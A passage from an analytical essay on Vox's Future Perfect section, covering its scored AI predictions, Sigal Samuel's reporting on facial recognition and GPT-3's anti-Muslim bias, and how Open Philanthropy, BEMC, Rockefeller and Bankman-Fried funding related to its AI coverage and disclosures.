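Few journalists at the time made predictions that anyone could mark right or wrong. Matthews and Piper, later joined by Samuel, published a list of predictions at the start of each year, gave each one a probability, and scored them at the end of the year. The probabilities show whether forecasters are as accurate as they expect to be. About eight of ten events rated at 80% should happen, and if all ten do, the forecaster was underconfident.

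Future Perfect's predictions for 2019 included two about AI. It gave a 90% chance that fully autonomous cars would not be on sale or in commercial service as taxis that year. This prediction held, since Waymo's paying passengers in Arizona still generally rode with a safety driver. Future Perfect also gave a 50% chance that DeepMind would produce a program that could beat people and existing software in a new domain. That January, DeepMind showed a StarCraft program that had beaten two professional players.

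Metaculus, a public forecasting website, turned Future Perfect's predictions for 2020 into questions for its users. The prediction closest to AI was that at least three more cities would ban facial recognition. Cambridge and Boston in Massachusetts and Portland in Oregon did so that year. According to Metaculus's copy of the 2021 list, the team predicted that an AI breakthrough would lead to a "game-changing advance in biology."

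AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, fits this description. In 2021 DeepMind and a European bioinformatics institute opened a database of its predictions covering the proteins in the human body. The institute's parent body, EMBL, noted that the magazine Science had made the work its Breakthrough of the Year. But DeepMind had announced AlphaFold's main result in November 2020, a month before the year began, and "game-changing" has no fixed meaning, so the prediction would have been hard to prove wrong.

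*22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right* (Matthews, Samuel and Piper, 2021) counted the year's correct predictions, and Vox's *Our New Year’s predictions and how they fared in 2022* (2022) reported the share that were correct. These scores are easy to read, but they treat a correct prediction made at 55% confidence the same as one made at 95%, so they ignore the probabilities that made the exercise unusual. There were also too few AI predictions to show whether the team was good at forecasting AI. None of those on the 2020 and 2021 lists concerned language models, which were about to change the field.

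Piper examined failed forecasts in *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*, published on 14 February 2020. They included Musk's promises of a self-driving Tesla by 2018 and then by 2020, and a 2016 headline's figure of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The cars could manage ordinary driving but had trouble with rare situations, which appear too seldom in the training data for a program to learn them well, and a single mistake on the road can kill someone. That October, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

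The article complements the Rutherford story in her explainer on AI risk because it covers the opposite error, in which people with a great deal of money at stake expected self-driving cars too soon. Language models then advanced faster than most experts expected. A reader of all three articles would have had good reason to distrust any confident date for AGI, early or late.

### Samuel and the harms already under way

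Samuel wrote about AI that was already affecting people. In *Some AI just shouldn't exist*, published on 19 April 2019, she discussed facial recognition software, which made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. A common proposal was to train it on more varied faces. This would make the software more accurate, but also more useful for watching communities that the police already watched closely. She argued that some systems should not be built.

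Her article of 29 May 2019, *10 things we should all demand from Big Tech right now*, proposed an algorithmic bill of rights, which she drew up with help from experts. Under it, people would know when an algorithm is making a decision about them, receive an explanation they can understand, and be able to challenge the result. She also called for consent before companies use personal data, testing for bias, and independent oversight. Legislators could act on most of this immediately, whereas Piper, in her explainer, asked readers to worry about a technical problem nobody knew how to solve.

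The two kinds of article carried different lessons about who was at fault. Samuel's readers would mostly conclude that companies were careless and needed rules. That was close to the simple story Piper was wary of spreading. Yet Samuel's case did not depend on predictions about future machines, and the people she described could not wait for the longer argument to be settled. Researchers on the two subjects often distrusted each other, and Piper eventually wrote about the split in August 2022, in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers. Here's why they're deeply divided.*

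Samuel, who had published a novel in 2015, also tried using GPT-2 for her own fiction. In *How I'm using AI to write my next novel*, published on 30 August 2019, she described feeding it passages of her work and using the strange continuations to loosen up her ideas, while doing the writing herself. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Gradient had regretted that withholding the full model would stop tinkerers from building things with it. Six months later, the staged release had made available a version that Samuel could use for her novel.

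Two years later she returned to the technology in *AI's Islamophobia problem*, published on 18 September 2021. Stanford researchers had asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence beginning "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 of 100 completions involved violence. The proportion was far lower when they substituted Christians. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this result, which the model had learned from the same internet text that made it fluent. That makes it a small, present-day example of the alignment problem as well as a case of bias. Better prompts helped, as Piper had suggested they would with other faults. When the researchers added flattering adjectives about Muslims, the violent completions fell to 20%, which was still higher than the rate for other religious groups.

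## Who paid for alignment research and for Future Perfect

Future Perfect and much of the alignment research it covered depended on donations. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of the research, is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also gave to causes such as farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. In 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

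### Open Philanthropy's AI grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research there.

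Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, the organisations building it would have far more influence over events than those that only studied the risks. It therefore wanted to be close to one of the builders, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. But most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to make AI more capable, so a grant for general support paid for that too.

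The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Two years later, Matthews used an essay by Christiano as the basis for his article about how AI might go wrong.

Open Philanthropy was slower to back the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gave $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and difficulty judging the technical quality of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI received another $2.65 million over two years in February 2019, according to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

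The largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, followed in 2020. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. About $1.46 million of the grant came from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) calculated that, including what remained of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy would provide roughly 60% of MIRI's budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding.

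Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grants went to CSET, a policy think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to start it. Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, led CSET. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.9 million over three years. The three grants total about $102 million, seven times what MIRI received in its four.

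CSET analyses how new technologies affect national and international security. It does not do technical alignment research, so the total for "AI risk" is much larger than the amount Open Philanthropy spent on alignment.

Open Philanthropy also put $2.3 million into the 2020 class of its AI fellowship, which supports doctoral students. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already a grantee by 2017, and Open Philanthropy hoped to improve its connections with OpenAI.

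### What Future Perfect made of the funder

Only about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, according to an estimate in Piper's explainer, so a single grantmaker could affect which ideas got tested and who had a job. A reporter might have asked whether researchers who needed its money felt free to disagree with the grantmaker, or why a funder so worried about AI was helping a laboratory build it.

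The second season of Future Perfect's podcast, in 2019, covered how donors had shaped the values of the movements they supported, "for good and sometimes for ill," as Piper put it, and how donors could bring an issue that few people took seriously into the mainstream. Open Philanthropy was trying to do that for AI risk.

Future Perfect's best-known AI articles from 2019 to 2021 covered how AI systems might fail or what companies had announced, and none was mainly about Open Philanthropy's influence. Piper came closest in her July 2019 article on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, where she said that investors must be willing to put safety first. She could have asked what Open Philanthropy had achieved for safety with the OpenAI board seat it had held for two years.

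A practical reason, as well as a shared outlook, probably explains the omission. Vox wrote for newcomers, who would need to learn what alignment was before they cared who paid for research on it. Piper said in her 2019 talk that a separate publication for effective altruists could report in more depth on the movement's organisations, including who ran them, but no such publication was doing so with Vox's reach.

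### The section's own donors

The Rockefeller Foundation funded Future Perfect's launch with $380,000 over 14 months. The foundation's spokesman, Matt Herrick, told Nieman Lab that wealthy people and new organisations were making big bets on reducing poverty, and that the project would explore their social impact. He did not mention AI. According to Piper, the grant paid for a few new writers, an editor, a social media manager and Matthews's full-time move from politics to Future Perfect. At about $27,000 a month, the grant was small for that many people, so Vox probably covered part of the cost.

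By autumn 2019 Rockefeller had decided not to renew its grant. Piper said Rockefeller was not particularly unhappy with the section, but that the grant had been a stretch from what it normally funded. Other donors had agreed to keep Future Perfect going for another year, though she could not yet name them.

The EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect lists the major donors, citing Vox's own funding page of 29 October 2021. After Rockefeller, they were James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Open Philanthropy is not on the list. It could still have made a smaller gift, but its absence fits what Piper had told the conference. She said Future Perfect "probably would not" take money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers, and possibly its own writers, might no longer feel that it could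 say whatever it thought.

That caution did not apply to every organisation close to the movement. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities to donors much as GiveWell recommends global health charities, and animal welfare was one of Future Perfect's main subjects.

McClave and the BEMC Foundation were in effect one donor. McClave was BEMC's president and built up its assets by donating his interests in the trading firm Jane Street. The foundation's 2021 tax return, which Siviq republishes, shows a payment of $611,527 to Future Perfect on 12 July 2021 and another $2,446,108 approved for later. The second figure is exactly four times the first, so BEMC had evidently promised five equal payments.

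Later returns fit that plan. Grantable's *Bemc Foundation*, a profile based on tax filings, shows that the foundation gave away $1,834,581 in 2022, equal to three of the payments. The 2023 return, available on Siviq, lists one more payment of $611,527. That brings the total to about $3.1 million in three years, roughly eight times Rockefeller's grant.

Future Perfect's staff doubled from four to eight in the last months of 2021, soon after the first payment. The timing suggests a connection, but other money probably paid for much of the growth, because Vox had spent only $183,215 of that payment by the following July. Vox had to report its spending because American law requires a private foundation to check how a business uses the foundation's grants. The reports showed McClave how Vox spent the money but gave him no say over articles.

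McClave and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, were indirectly linked through Anthropic, an AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic listed both men among the investors in its first funding round, which raised $124 million. McClave also took part in the next round, according to the EA Forum. These investments don't show that Open Philanthropy's money reached Vox, but they gave McClave, the section's largest known donor, a financial interest in a company the section covered.

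The question came up almost at once, since the EA Forum cites a 2021 piece by Piper as a source on Anthropic's first funding round. Years later, Vox's articles about Anthropic carried a note saying that BEMC's main funder had been an early investor in the company and had no editorial input.

BEMC's earlier payments were for Future Perfect's general operations. It gave another $2.4 million in 2024, and its description of that grant mentioned expanded coverage of AI safety, along with public health, animal welfare and other subjects. An investor in an AI company was by then helping to pay for more reporting on whether AI was safe. The 2024 grant came after the coverage of 2019 to 2021, and the filings do not show whether McClave had asked for more coverage of AI safety.

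### What the money allowed

Vox sold advertising on Future Perfect's pages as it did elsewhere, but the section did not need the income to survive. Grants paid for the staff, so no article had to attract enough readers to justify its cost. Piper called page views a bonus for Vox's main business, but said they were still pretty important because writers want people to read their work.

Stories about AI already drew readers, so the main benefit of the funding for that coverage was probably more time for reporting and writing. Piper would have found it harder to justify the weeks she spent on her explainer on AI risk if she had needed to meet a monthly target. She said that with more money, the section could also try stranger stories and do more reporting on the ground.

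Grants brought a different kind of insecurity. Rockefeller stopped funding Future Perfect after one grant, a decision that readers had no part in and that had little to do with the quality of the work. Future Perfect then had to find another funder who liked what it did.

### Disclosure, and what it leaves out

Vox (2018) promised that grants would not affect its editorial independence. It required writers to step aside from a story or disclose a conflict of interest "when editorially appropriate", and told them not to donate to causes that could compromise their coverage. Matthews later wrote that Future Perfect's standard terms let it own its work and control what it published.

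In practice, fundraising and editing overlapped somewhat. Matthews and Klein had pursued the Rockefeller grant themselves. In her 2019 talk, Piper told an audience of effective altruists that Future Perfect would do more good if it were twice as big, and said, "we'll take your money." She was partly joking, but some of her listeners worked for organisations she might have to report on.

In her 2018 AI explainer, Piper disclosed in her discussion of MIRI that she had donated to it in 2017 and 2018. Readers who suspected her of favouring MIRI could then give less weight to what she wrote about it or look for another opinion.

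Disclosing Piper's donations to MIRI could do little about how her outlook shaped the explainer. She presumably donated because she already thought MIRI's work was important, and she would probably have written much the same explainer if she had never donated. Her outlook also affected parts that had nothing to do with MIRI, such as how much space to give Etzioni's doubts, or whether to count academics who worked on related problems when showing how neglected the field was. Knowing about the donations could not help readers correct for those choices.

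An editor who doubted the case for worrying about AI, or a colleague from outside the movement, could have challenged such choices before publication. Piper, however, had doubted that outsiders would cover AI well.

Vox continued to disclose its donors. Samuel's donation guide, *Want to help animals?* (Vox, 2025), drew on recommendations from Animal Charity Evaluators and disclosed that the group had helped fund Future Perfect since 2020. This conflict was more direct than Piper's because the article sent readers to a donor's own list. In its *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026), Vox promises to disclose current grant relationships when writing about the companies involved.

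### Bankman-Fried's grant

In August 2022 the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors and had led the second investment round in Anthropic. The grant came after the AI coverage of 2019 to 2021, so it cannot have influenced that work. But the concern Piper had described in 2019, that money from Open Philanthropy might make readers doubt the section's freedom, could apply to Bankman-Fried's money too.

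FTX collapsed that November, after using billions of dollars of its customers' money to support Bankman-Fried's hedge fund. Future Perfect paused the project, which it had planned for 2023. In an article about the collapse, Matthews disclosed the grant and said his colleagues were discussing "the best way to do good with it." He argued that giving the money back was complicated because nobody could be sure it would reach FTX's victims.

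He had a point, because money returned to the foundation might have gone to lawyers or other creditors. But asking how to do the most good with the grant assumed that Future Perfect had the right to decide where the money went, when it might have belonged to people who had lost their savings.

Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*, published in December 2022, called Matthews's article "an arrogant defense" of effective altruism. Defector, a news site owned by its staff, had asked Matthews and Vox how much of the grant they had spent and who was deciding what to do with the rest, but got no answer before publication. On 19 December a Vox spokesperson replied that the section had spent $14,000 before the news broke and would give the rest to a restitution fund if someone created one. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* reported this conditional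 promise as a plan to return the money.

Defector complained that news organisations had come to rely on very rich people and had little idea what to do when a donor turned out to be a thief. It did not accuse Bankman-Fried of buying favourable coverage. Vox was far from the biggest recipient. ProPublica had received $5 million and The Intercept $500,000, both for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. The Intercept also published an article criticising Bankman-Fried's political spending without disclosing his grant, and later called the omission a mistake.

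Future Perfect's reporting on Bankman-Fried is good evidence that the grant had not made it timid. On 16 November, days after FTX's bankruptcy, Piper published an exchange of messages in which he admitted that he had talked about ethics partly to help his reputation. This was about as close as a journalist is likely to get to her imagined case of GiveWell buying yachts. But by then many news organisations were investigating FTX. It is harder to know whether a writer would have looked as closely at a generous donor before anything went wrong.

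### Matthews joins the funder

On 28 October 2025, Roush reported that Matthews was leaving Vox for Open Philanthropy (*Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, 2025), which had been renamed Coefficient Giving by the time he started. Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* says that he joined in December 2025 as an associate program officer and works on grants from its Abundance and Growth Fund, which is separate from its AI grants. Bryan Walsh followed him in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer (Roush, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Matthews and Walsh were two of the eight people who worked for Future Perfect in December 2021.

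These moves support the view that Future Perfect's writers and Open Philanthropy thought alike about which problems mattered, but they are weak evidence of anything worse. Matthews changed jobs more than six years after his article on Christiano's essay, and nothing suggests that he was hoping for a grantmaking job when he wrote it. The article's main error is also evidence against such a motive. By treating influence as a matter of persuasion, Matthews made the warning from Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, sound milder than Christiano had intended.
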